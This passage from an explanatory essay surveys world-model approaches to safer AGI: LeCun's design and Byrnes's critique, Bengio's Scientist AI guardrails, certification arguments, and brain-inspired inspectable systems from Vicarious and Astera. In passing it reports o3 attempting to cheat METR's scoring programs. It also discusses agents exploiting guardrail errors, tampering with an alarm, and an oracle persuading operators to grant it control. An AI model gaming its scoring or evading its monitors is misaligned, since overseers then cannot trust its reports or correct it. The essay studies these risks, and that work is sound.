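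Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. People have selfish drives too, yet most also have some concern for others, and he guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code. But nobody knows what those lines are, and he thinks researchers should find out before they build the rest of the system. He admits he had to guess at what LeCun meant, so his prediction of disaster is less well supported than his more modest conclusion that nobody has specified an intrinsic cost that gives us good reason to expect safe behaviour.

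LeCun didn't reply in the discussion under Byrnes's essay, but he has defended his general view elsewhere. A reader of Vendrov's essay points to a 2019 Facebook debate between LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. There LeCun linked to a Scientific American article he had co-written, which argues that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. This doesn't rebut Byrnes's argument, because his agent has no such drive and seeks control only to keep its battery charged or satisfy its curiosity.

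LeCun's better reply is to compare AI with turbojets and cars, which engineers made safe through repeated refinement. If the first versions of his agent are weak, their mistakes will be small, and engineers can add guardrails as they learn what goes wrong. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because a planner can keep finding new errors after engineers correct the old ones. The Hugging Face agents, though built on a different design, show how a fault in a test can go unnoticed until capable systems have exploited it. Engineers also have long practice with aircraft, but aircraft don't plan around their safety checks.

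### V-JEPA 2 and AMI

Researchers at Meta have built parts of LeCun's world model. V-JEPA learned by predicting summaries of the hidden parts of videos rather than their pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes its successor, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the successor identified the action in 77.3% of clips from Something-Something v2, a test of understanding motion. On Epic-Kitchens-100, which tests anticipating what someone in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7% on a measure that gives credit if the right action is among the model's first five guesses.

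For the classification tests, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the answers from V-JEPA 2's internal numbers. The probe's success shows that those numbers contain information about actions that people can name. But an engineer has to know what to look for, as with the Othello network, and here also needs labelled examples of it.

The researchers then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC to predict the effects of a robot's actions, using only 62 hours of robot video without task labels, or roughly one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. The model could plan grasping movements for real robot arms in places that were not in its training data, without a reward or task-specific training. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching and then learn the effects of its own actions from relatively little experience.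 It also somewhat supports the feasibility claim, though grasping objects is a small part of what people do.

The experiment did not address the harder safety questions. As *V-JEPA 2* explains, the robot planned "with given subgoals", so people did the job that LeCun assigns to the configurator. The cost function measured only how close a predicted state was to the goal, which is far simpler than an intrinsic cost with social drives and guardrails. The researchers also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. World models and language models can evidently work together, even if LeCun is critical of language models on their own.

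LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research and couldn't promise a product within three months, as an ordinary AI start-up might. Nabla, a French digital health company, is an early partner. AMI says its systems will be "controllable and safe". The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported that LeCun had given no definite date for the first world model.

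At the RAISE summit in July, LeCun said he still regards language models as a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He accepts that they write code well and will become more useful, The News International reports, so their recent progress with software doesn't refute him. AMI's robots would have to outperform language-model systems at physical tasks to show that he is right. AMI plans to release much of its code openly, which could let outsiders check whether a guardrail written for one version of its world model still works on the next.

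## Bengio's Scientist AI: causal theories without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered deep learning alongside LeCun, wants to avoid the problem of what to put in a cost function by building a system that estimates what is true and leaves decisions to others. The theorems about agents imply that a capable enough agent must have a world model. Bengio is betting that the converse is false, and that a machine can understand the world very well without pursuing goals.

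Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this machine *Scientist AI*. It would have two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that could explain what people have observed. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, taking all the theories into account. It keeps no memory between questions. Developers would train both components to explain data and never reward either for what happens after it gives an answer.

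### Averaging over theories

Suppose an AI agent runs a dam. Heavy rain is coming, and the agent proposes to release water tonight to make room for it. A gauge downstream shows that the river is unusually low, and three theories could explain the reading. There may be a drought, the gauge may be faulty, or fallen trees may be holding the water back above the gauge. If trees are blocking the river, the release could break the jam and send a wave through a campsite.

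The world model gives each theory a weight:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ is a theory and D is the data. P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(τ) is the theory's weight before any data comes in, which is lower for theories that take longer to write down. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

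To estimate the risk of an action, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ)

With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm from the release | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Fallen trees | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Average | | | 0.047 |

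A network trained in the ordinary way might learn only the drought theory and output a risk of 1%. The average is higher because it includes an unlikely theory with a terrible outcome. New evidence changes the weights. Suppose a walker reports deep water above the gauge, and that such a report has a probability of 0.9 if there is a jam and 0.1 otherwise. The weight of the fallen-trees theory then rises from 0.05 to 0.32, which raises the average risk to about 20%.

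### The average and the cautious rule

Bengio's system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of each action an agent proposes. If the dam's owners set the risk limit at 5%, the average of 4.7% would allow the release, though the walker's call could change that decision.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) offer a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The others could outvote that person. But the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm can't be lower than that person's, so a guardrail that relies on it won't underestimate the danger.

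Since almost any disaster follows from some absurd theory, the rule considers only plausible ones. It ranks the theories by weight, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is then

max P(harm | action, τ), over the plausible theories τ

If α is 0.04, the fallen-trees theory just qualifies, the estimate is 60%, and the guardrail blocks the release. Raising α to 0.1 excludes the theory and lowers the estimate to 4%, which is below the average, so the rule is cautious only when α is small.

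The paper proves that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk. This holds even if the kind of data changes over time. But the true theory has to be among the candidates, and nobody knows its starting weight. If it were one in a million, roughly the weight of a theory 20 bits long (less than three letters of ordinary text), the owners would have to set α below 0.00000005 to be 95% sure of the bound. An α that low lets in so many theories that in one of them, almost anything the dam does might well end in a flood. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems they haven't solved.

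They also tried the rules in a simple game. A player chooses among ten levers whose average rewards it must learn, but a reward above a certain size blows up the machine and ends the game. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail prevented most explosions by forbidding almost every move, so the player earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. In between, it had no clear advantage over the average. A computer could consider every theory because the game had only 1,024 possible settings, but it couldn't do this for a river.

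The game also revealed a problem with judging actions one at a time. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let many games end in an explosion if it allowed a 10% risk on each move. A game could last 25 moves, and

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

The cautious rule has one advantage that the game didn't test. Suppose the agent could disconnect the dam's flood alarm. In one theory "harm" means a flood, and in another it means that the alarm records a flood. As long as the alarm works, both theories fit the data equally well, so experience can't rule out the wrong one. If α is small enough, the rule keeps both theories, and the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the alarm, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harmful. o3 attempted this kind of cheating with METR's scoring programs.

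Blocking an action isn't always safe either. If holding the water back carries a 20% risk that the dam will overflow, a guardrail that stops a release with a 4.7% risk makes things worse. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the risk of harm if the system acts with the risk if it abstains.

People still have to describe what counts as harm, much as LeCun's engineers have to write the intrinsic cost. Bengio's approach tolerates vague wording better, because the system can weigh several interpretations of an instruction and block an action even if it is dangerous under only some of them.

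### Theories that people can read

The theories would consist of statements in ordinary or formal language, with links showing what causes what. An engineer at the dam could see that most of the 4.7% comes from the fallen-trees theory and ask what evidence supports it. Under the 2025 proposal, users could question any part of an explanation in more depth, as scientists do when they review one another's work. LeCun's world model would instead give the engineer a list of unlabelled numbers.

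But the engineer could read the theories and still not know how the system reached its answer. Averaging over every theory would take far too long, so the inference machine is a neural network that is trained on examples generated from the theories and then answers directly. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition. They accept that the most precise answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". For example, the network might wrongly output a risk of 2% alongside the three theories in the table. The engineer could find the mistake by doing the multiplication for three theories, but nobody could do that for a million.

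The 2026 design deals with part of this problem. A network called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, such as "fallen trees are blocking the river". A second network, the Predictor, estimates how likely each statement is, and the system calculates its answer from these estimates. The explanation is then part of the calculation, which is better than having Cyc justify a language model's answer after the fact. But the Predictor can also answer directly, which leaves no such explanation to check.

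Even in the slower mode, each estimate comes from a network that people can't read. If the Predictor gave the fallen trees a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the explanation would look just as reasonable, and the engineer would need independent evidence to dispute the number. Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalizes inconsistent estimates, so a misleading explanation should make the system less accurate. But they acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully solved this problem.

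They also try to stop the system from treating what people write as true. If a ranger writes that the river is dry, the training data records only that the ranger wrote it. Whether the river is dry is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. The Predictor learns to explain why the ranger wrote the message, rather than to continue it as a language model would, and one explanation is that the ranger was mistaken or lying. Engineers who ask about the river should then get an estimate of whether it is dry instead of an imitation of a ranger. This depends on the network learning to distinguish what people say from what is true, even in areas where almost all its data consists of things people said. The paper assumes the network can do this and says researchers need to test it.

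### The cost of finding the right theory

The 2025 paper argues that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large neural network. A system that has learned the rules can generate as many practice games as the available computing power allows, so it should need less real data than a language model does.

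Finding the rules is hard when nobody supplies them. The paper compares the search to looking for all the world's mountains without sight, using only an altimeter. No rule for combining theories can make up for one that is missing. If the world model never generates the theory about fallen trees, the other two theories share all the weight, the average falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, and even the cautious estimate is only 4%.

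Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. They also argue that more computing power would bring its estimates closer to the correct ones, whereas language models have sometimes become more deceptive with more training. This is attractive, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, which no real guardrail has. The methods they wanted to use had so far produced only short theories about narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading ones. Bengio also thinks a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If he is right, guardrails will become more expensive as the agents they check become more capable.

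### Can a predictor have no goals?

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a skilled enough system might persuade its operators to give it more control. Its predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer who rewarded the system whenever its published forecasts came true could teach it to make forecasts that cause panics.

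Bengio's answer is to train the Predictor on a fixed set of data, so that its answers can't affect its score. Developers also mustn't use real-world results to choose between versions of it. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. The Predictor can still forecast what would happen if it made an announcement, by treating the announcement as an intervention, like pushing down the barometer's needle. If announcing either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" would make it come true, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

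This answers the banking example well, but companies may find the rule hard to follow. A company that releases two versions and keeps the one its customers prefer has selected a system for its effects on people, even if it trained each version properly.

The 2026 paper also considers whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. It proves that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that score about equally well in training. C is the most that training could multiply this share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require either many underestimates of risk that fit together or a few very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

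These arguments are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that either number is small. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, and one underestimate at the dam could flood the campsite.

### Research needs plans

Scientists do more than estimate probabilities. They choose what to study, decide which experiment to run next, and give up on ideas that aren't working. A system without goals might therefore be safe but of little use for research.

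Bengio says people can get AI's benefits without building agents, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. He and his co-authors argue that people can use a system's probabilities to design experiments. A standard method is to pick the experiment expected to remove the most uncertainty about which theory is true.

At the dam, the engineer might have time either to test the gauge or to send a drone to look for fallen trees. If both checks are perfectly reliable, testing the gauge removes an average of 0.81 bits of uncertainty and the drone removes only 0.29, because a jam is so unlikely. The standard method therefore recommends testing the gauge, even though the result can't change the decision. The estimated risk would be 4% if the test found a fault and 4.9% if it didn't, both below the 5% limit. The drone could change the decision, because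 finding a jam would raise the estimate to 60%.

The engineer can fix this by asking which check is most likely to change the decision about the release. The Predictor could answer this without caring about the campers, but somebody has to care about them, or there would be no reason to prefer the drone. Bengio is right that planning doesn't require a goal inside the Predictor, but the research project as a whole still has one.

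In the 2026 design, ordinary code outside the Predictor handles any planning, and the guardrail checks the code's proposals. The safety argument doesn't cover this code when it acts as an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then doing it. Scientist AI therefore supports a narrower version of the values claim. If it works, a system's goals would be in code that people can read and change, but Scientist AI wouldn't make those goals good.

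### Certifying the whole system

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that testing alone can't justify certifying such a system, or any other large neural network, as safe. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It might pass 120 tests and still fail the next one. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a *tractable theory* of it, an account simple enough for us to prove that it works for numbers nobody has tested. In Worden's view, the only complete theory of a neural network is a list of billions of weights, from which we can prove nothing general.

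Worden goes too far in saying that a passed test is evidence only about that one case. If the table got more than one answer in a thousand wrong, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests chosen at random. Statistics can therefore support a safety claim without a theory of how the device works, but only if later questions resemble the tests. An agent looking for a plan the guardrail will accept doesn't choose its questions at random, so Worden's warning applies most strongly to guardrails. The 2024 paper leaves open how to keep an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

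Worden thinks a neural network can be part of a safe system if a world model has a veto over it and people have a tractable theory of the two together. He approves of Bengio's use of probabilities, but he wants engineers to build the world model from explicit symbols or conventional software. Scientist AI would fail by that standard because its inference machine is a neural network. He also says the world model has to cover people as well as physics. For instance, at the dam it would have to predict whether the campers will leave when they hear a siren. If engineers had to write down such knowledge by hand, they would face the same labour as Cyc's staff.

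In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of York, asks what would make a world model adequate. Zou separates prediction from *assurance*, or justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A self-driving car may have learned that collisions are more common in fog, but assurance also requires knowing how much less safe the car becomes when its sensors get worse, and at what point it should stop. That calls for a causal model, a measure of uncertainty, and a clear statement of the conditions under which the safety claim holds.

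Scientist AI is designed to provide the causal model and the uncertainty, but the stated conditions are harder to provide. Bengio and colleagues judge safety relative to the best conclusions that the data supports, and they leave open whether the data contains enough information to recognize every important hazard. To certify the dam's guardrail, an inspector would have to find out whether the guardrail had any data on fallen trees. Zou proposes "structural causal world models" to address such problems, but has only announced them so far.

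### What LawZero has built

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop Scientist AI. TRT World reported that it began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 he had become much more optimistic and was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He attributed the change to a line of research rather than a single discovery.

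LawZero's July 2026 paper presents that research as a mathematical argument. It lists requirements for the step that separates facts from reported claims, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Later that month NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale, which suggests much of this work was still to come. The lever game does measure the guardrail rules, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained Scientist AI could recognize danger in an unfamiliar situation.

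The July paper says that a true Scientist AI shouldn't start from an existing language model, since it might inherit human drives, but that researchers could still learn something by retraining a language model with the new method and comparing it with ordinary ones. They could have the retrained model check plans from capable agents, including some rewarded for getting harmful plans past it. They could then count the harmful plans it allows and the harmless ones it blocks.

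## Astera and inspectable models drawn from the brain

Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal, but Dileep George and his colleagues have already built small systems whose internal models people can inspect, drawing many of the ideas from neuroscience. George now leads AI research at the Astera Institute, which has promised a decade of funding to turn such ideas into AGI. His earlier systems are a good place to look for evidence that an inspectable design can scale up.

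### What Astera is paying for

McCaleb writes that Astera appointed George in February 2026 and committed more than $1 billion to the effort over ten years. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Vicarious, a start-up whose business Alphabet's robotics company later acquired. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who worked with him at both companies, leads research on world models with several levels of detail, which should let a system plan far ahead without working out every small step.

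A second team, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, studies the brain itself. Astera has promised the team more than $600 million over a decade. Tsao's hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining elementary units according to rules, much as a speaker builds sentences from words. Her team plans to record from many neurons at once, work out the code, and then induce activity in the brain to see whether it has the predicted effect. This is a more demanding test of interpretability than describing a representation, because researchers who can change one and correctly predict the result probably understand it. Researchers tested the Othello network's representation of the board in the same way.

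McCaleb's safety case is partly that current models are hard to interpret. He adds that nobody knows how to build a system whose goals stay aligned with human values in circumstances its training didn't cover. An older page from Astera argues that some routes to AGI are probably safer than others, and that it would be valuable to find out whether brain-like AI is one of the safer ones. This is a good reason to do the research even for someone who doubts that brain-like AI is safe.

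It is less clear that Astera should publish what it finds. McCaleb wants to share results because he thinks spreading work across the field is better for progress than secrecy. The older page included a promise to consider safety before releasing code or results. If the research showed that a brain-like AI was dangerous, other people might also learn how to build one from the same findings.

Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six research questions. They cover learning from experience, working out which actions earned a delayed reward, planning, counterfactual reasoning, world models and the structure of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. None is about interpretability or alignment. Perhaps Astera expects this research to produce readable systems anyway, as George's earlier work did on a small scale.

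### Letters made of parts

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) describes building AGI as a search for the right *inductive biases*, the assumptions a learner starts with. Too few assumptions make learning slow, while the wrong ones keep the learner from coping with anything new. The paper proposes looking for good ones in the brain. Its case study is the Recursive Cortical Network, a vision model that Vicarious tested on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep programs out.

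An ordinary image network has to learn almost everything about letters from examples, but the Recursive Cortical Network starts with what Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) calls "scaffolding". It assumes that a picture contains objects in front of a background, and that an object's outline can vary separately from its surface. It therefore represents an A as an arrangement of lines and corners, whatever the letter's colour or texture. These parts can shift to fit a stretched letter, but links between neighbouring parts limit how far they move apart. To read a CAPTCHA, the model searches for the letters that best explain the pixels, and assigns pixels to letters as part of the same search.

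A single model solved 66.6% of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA and between 57% and 65% of those from three other providers. People solve 87.4% of the reCAPTCHA puzzles, according to Inside Science. Security experts consider a type of CAPTCHA broken once programs can solve 1% of its puzzles. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reports that the model needed only five training examples of each character. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that it beat deep neural networks on a separate test of reading text in photographs, using one three-hundredth of the training data. The model also kept working when Vicarious moved the letters slightly apart, a change that sharply reduced the accuracy of a conventional network trained on CAPTCHAs.

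A person can check the model's reading by looking at the pixels it assigned to each letter, and can easily see if it has mistaken a stray line for the tail of a Q. Vicarious says that this kind of structure helps interpretability, but it measured accuracy and the amount of data, not interpretability. Letters are also unusually easy to check because anyone who inspects the model already knows how to read.

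### Schema Networks and altered Breakout

Vicarious' second system, described in *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), learned rules of cause and effect from the video game Breakout. The player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. People who have learned the game can still play with the paddle raised a little, because they know that the paddle moves the ball and the ball breaks the bricks. The researchers wanted their program to have the same knowledge.

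The program divides the screen into *entities*, such as bits of brick, ball or paddle, each with attributes such as its type and position. A *schema* is a rule that predicts one attribute or reward from conditions a moment earlier. In a version of the game where the colour of a brick determines the reward, the program might learn:

gain a point ← ball touches brick AND brick is blue

gain a point ← ball touches brick AND brick is green

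lose a point ← ball touches brick AND brick is red

Any one schema is enough to produce its result, so the program can tell apart several causes of the same event. It gathers data by playing, with an occasional random move, and adds schemas one at a time. It accepts only schemas that made no false predictions in the data, then removes any unnecessary conditions from them.

To plan, the program works backwards from the earliest point it seems able to win. It finds the schema that would produce that point, then looks for ways to satisfy the schema's conditions. For example, for the ball to reach a blue brick, it must be travelling upwards a moment before, and the paddle must be under it before that. The program then tries to avoid losing points along the way.

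Kansky and colleagues trained the program on a small version of Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time that learned which moves to make without building a model of the game. Some copies of A3C also received information about the entities.

| Average score | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
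|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised by a few pixels | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall across the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The comparison gave A3C an advantage, because its figures come from the best two of five training attempts, while those for the Schema Network average all five. Information about entities helped A3C with the raised paddle and with juggling, so ready-made objects account for some of the Schema Network's lead. They made little difference in the other two games, where the lead must come from something else in the design, most likely the causal rules and the planning that uses them.

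Another test measured whether the programs had learned what causes rewards. During training, the bricks that took away a point were scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 and the better version of A3C averaged 1.55, but each program's scores varied by about as much as the gap between the two averages, so this result is less convincing than the others.

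Kansky and colleagues say that people can interpret the learned rules and that a wrong prediction is easier to trace to its source. This follows from the design, because if the program predicts a point from a red brick, an engineer can look for the schema that produced the prediction. The team didn't test whether engineers could do this in practice, or how many schemas an engineer could keep track of. The team also supplied the readable names. A vision system is supposed to find the entities, but in these experiments the team provided them and gave each entity one of 53 labels for parts of the bricks, paddle, walls and ball. The program had no information about what the labels meant.

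The game was also simple in that nothing happened by chance, the program was always given the position of every object, and every variable was either on or off. The learning method couldn't handle contradictory data, so the team removed contradictions beforehand. Schema Networks are good evidence that explicit causal rules help a program adapt. They provide less evidence about brain-inspired design, because the idea of a schema came from earlier AI research and not from recordings of neurons.

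### A corridor with two identical squares

*Clone-structured cognitive graphs* are more closely connected to the brain because they model the hippocampus, which animals use for memory and navigation. In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) set out to explain how an animal can build a map when different places look the same.

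Suppose a robot wanders at random along a corridor of five squares and can see only the colour of the floor beneath it:

red – grey – blue – grey – green

A model with one node for each colour makes wrong predictions about paths through grey. When the robot moves right from a grey square, it reaches blue half the time and green the other half. Since moving right from red leads to grey, the model predicts that two moves to the right from red might lead to green, but they actually lead to blue.

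A cognitive graph gives each colour several nodes, called *clones*. All the grey clones respond to a grey floor, but each has its own arrows to other nodes. At first the arrows are random. The learning program uses them to estimate which clone the robot was on at each step of its walk, given what it saw before and after. It then adjusts the arrows to fit those estimates and repeats both steps many times. If one grey clone happens to have a slightly stronger link to red, the program assigns it more of the visits that began at red, which strengthens the link further.

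The data strongly favour separate clones. Each time the robot leaves grey, the model with a single grey node gives a probability of only 0.5 to the colour that comes next. After 20 such moves, its probability for the whole record is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

A model that has worked out which grey square the robot is on predicts every one of those colours with certainty. The learned graph might look like this:

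| Clone | Colour | After a move left | After a move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Red | – | 4 |
| 4 | Grey | 17 | 9 |
| 9 | Blue | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | Grey | 9 | 20 |
| 20 | Green | 12 | – |

The clone numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can draw the five nodes, join them with lines and recognize the corridor. A person can also follow the model's uncertainty. If the robot starts on a grey square, clones 4 and 12 are equally active. If it then moves right and sees green, it must have started on the square represented by clone 12. To get from red to green, the planner returns the route 17, 4, 9, 12, 20, which an inspector can read before the robot moves.

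George and colleagues ran the method on larger versions of this problem. In one, a room had 48 locations but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model had learned a map with the right layout, apart from a few duplicate nodes that didn't affect its behaviour. In another, the model explored two rooms separately. The rooms overlapped in one corner, and the first room also contained a patch identical to the overlap. The model joined the rooms at the correct corner, kept the identical patch separate, and could plan routes from one room to the other, though it had never travelled between them.

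The authors call the representations "easy to interpret and manipulate". To show that they are easy to interpret, the authors drew the learned graphs and compared them with the rooms they had designed. They have stronger evidence that the representations are easy to manipulate. They kept the arrows from one room and moved the model to another room with the same layout but different observations. After only 20 steps along the edge, the model found the shortest way back through squares it had never visited. When they blocked the route, it found another. The arrows evidently represented the layout, because the model could use them with new observations.

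In another experiment, a simulated rat ran through a maze whose two routes shared a corridor, with one route turning left at the end and the other right. The model learned separate clones of the corridor for the two routes, as real rats seem to do. Someone who knew which clones belonged to which route could tell which way the rat would turn while it was still in the corridor. This comes close to reading an intention, and similar early warning of what an AI system will do would be valuable.

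The clones show where the rat is going, but they don't show why. In the planning experiments, a person picks the goal and the model finds a route to it. Cognitive graphs therefore support the transparency claim, at least for small worlds, but they are not evidence for or against the values claim.

### Monty and the planner from Graz

Jeff Hawkins, who co-invented the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, thinks the neocortex consists of hundreds of thousands of *cortical columns*, each of which builds models of the world and makes predictions. His company Numenta, where George once worked on an earlier theory of the neocortex, is turning this idea into software through its Thousand Brains Project. The project's system, Monty, is meant to learn from sensation and movement together. The Gates Foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million for the work, according to *The Gates Foundation backs an AI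 wildcard* (Quach, 2024).

A system made of many small models might be easier to inspect than one large network, because an engineer could examine each model's guess about an object. The engineer would still have to understand how thousands of guesses become one decision. This possible advantage is inferred from the design. Quach reports two reasons for interest in the approach, neither related to inspection: Hawkins expects it to lead to truly intelligent machines, and he says the Gates Foundation thought it would help with global health.

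Quach adds that some people describe the neocortex as pure understanding, without the emotions and survival instincts that come from other parts of the brain. A machine that copied only the neocortex might lack our worst drives, though Byrnes still expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous.

The other recent example is a planner by Hui Lin, Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues, which TU Graz announced in July in *Brain-inspired AI developed by Graz University of Technology* (2026). It extends a model from Stöckl and Maass's *Local prediction-learning enables neural networks to plan* (2022), which also learned a map of its surroundings. The new planner gives every situation a position in a mathematical space, where related situations are close together and each action is a step in some direction. It samples possible next steps with some randomness and favours those that point towards the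 goal, rather than calculating a whole route in advance.

In a simplified version, the goal is 3 units to the east and 4 to the north. The planner scores a step by multiplying its east and north parts by those distances and adding the results:

score = 3 × (east) + 4 × (north)

A step north scores 4, a step east 3 and a step south −4. The planner usually goes north, but because of the randomness it sometimes goes east, which can get it around a wall.

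This kind of decision is comparatively easy to interpret, because an engineer can see why the planner chose a step without knowing what any of its numbers stand for. Suppose that training mixed the two directions together, as it mixed the brightness of the two lamps into *t* and *d*. Neither number would mean "east" or "north", but the three scores would still be 4, 3 and −4, because rotating a map doesn't change which way leads to the goal. The scores measure only progress towards the goal, though, so they wouldn't show whether the step north crosses a flower bed.

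The team tested the planner on two-dimensional navigation, a more abstract problem with many dimensions, and assembling and dismantling a silhouette made of building blocks. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* says the planner coped with changed conditions without retraining. The tests measured whether the planner reached its goals, not whether people could explain its choices. The preprint, *Neural sampling from cognitive maps supports goal-directed planning and imagination*, describes the solutions as heuristic, so they may not be the best ones. Maass calls the work "relatively early". Supporters also cite the brain's 20-watt power use, which inspired the model but doesn't measure how much power the model uses.

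### A trip to buy avocados

Rao and colleagues want similar structure in systems as large as today's language models. Their robot has to go to the shop and buy the avocado, not just press it. The top level of the trip has a few large steps, such as getting to the car, driving and finding the fruit. Each contains smaller steps, down to the movement of a hand on a door.

Their design has separate networks for prediction and action at every level. Choosing "drive to the shop" at the top level generates a whole policy for the level below, and the predicted state generates a matching model of what will happen there. The lower level runs until it finishes, runs out of time or meets a problem it can't solve, and then control returns to the top. The parts can be reused, which is what Rao and colleagues mean by *compositional structure*. For example, getting to the car is the same for a trip to work,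 and a building that repeats two kinds of room needs only two room models.

Rao and colleagues also want predictions to depend on actions. When a robot decides to press an avocado, the network that chose the action sends a copy of the command to the network that makes predictions. If the second network predicts that the fruit will give way and it doesn't, the robot has evidence against the sentence "This avocado is soft". Language models lack this kind of check. Rao and colleagues also object to using human ratings to adjust the same network that predicts text, because the network then no longer predicts its data faithfully.

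*Episodic memory* is the third missing part. A language model treats its recent text as one long sequence and often overlooks information in the middle. The brain can't store everything it has just seen, so the hippocampus keeps the important episodes. Rao and colleagues suggest an AI system should save the most surprising episodes and learn from new combinations of them during a period of "sleep".

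Some of this would help an inspector. Someone who asks why the robot is opening the garage could look one level up and find that it is on its way to the shop. A stored episode might show which experience the robot was relying on. However, the upper levels would consist of learned numbers, so the inspector would have to find out which ones represent "on the way to the shop". An inspector who approved the robot in the evening would also have to check it again the next morning, after it had slept.

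The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, supported by evidence from neuroscience and from small models that learned the parts of handwritten digits or navigated simple mazes. It also proposes a compromise in which an existing language model handles conversation and the new networks handle the physical world. This combination could be more capable than the brain-inspired networks alone, but the language model would be no easier to interpret.

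### Did the brain-inspired part do the work?

In December 2025, Rao and colleagues gave ARC-AGI-2 as an example of what language models do badly. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by March 2026, a system combining three leading language models had scored 72.9%, at about $39 a puzzle. It scored 94.5% on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1. Astera measures its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI, and the ARC results show how quickly such a gap can narrow without help from neuroscience.

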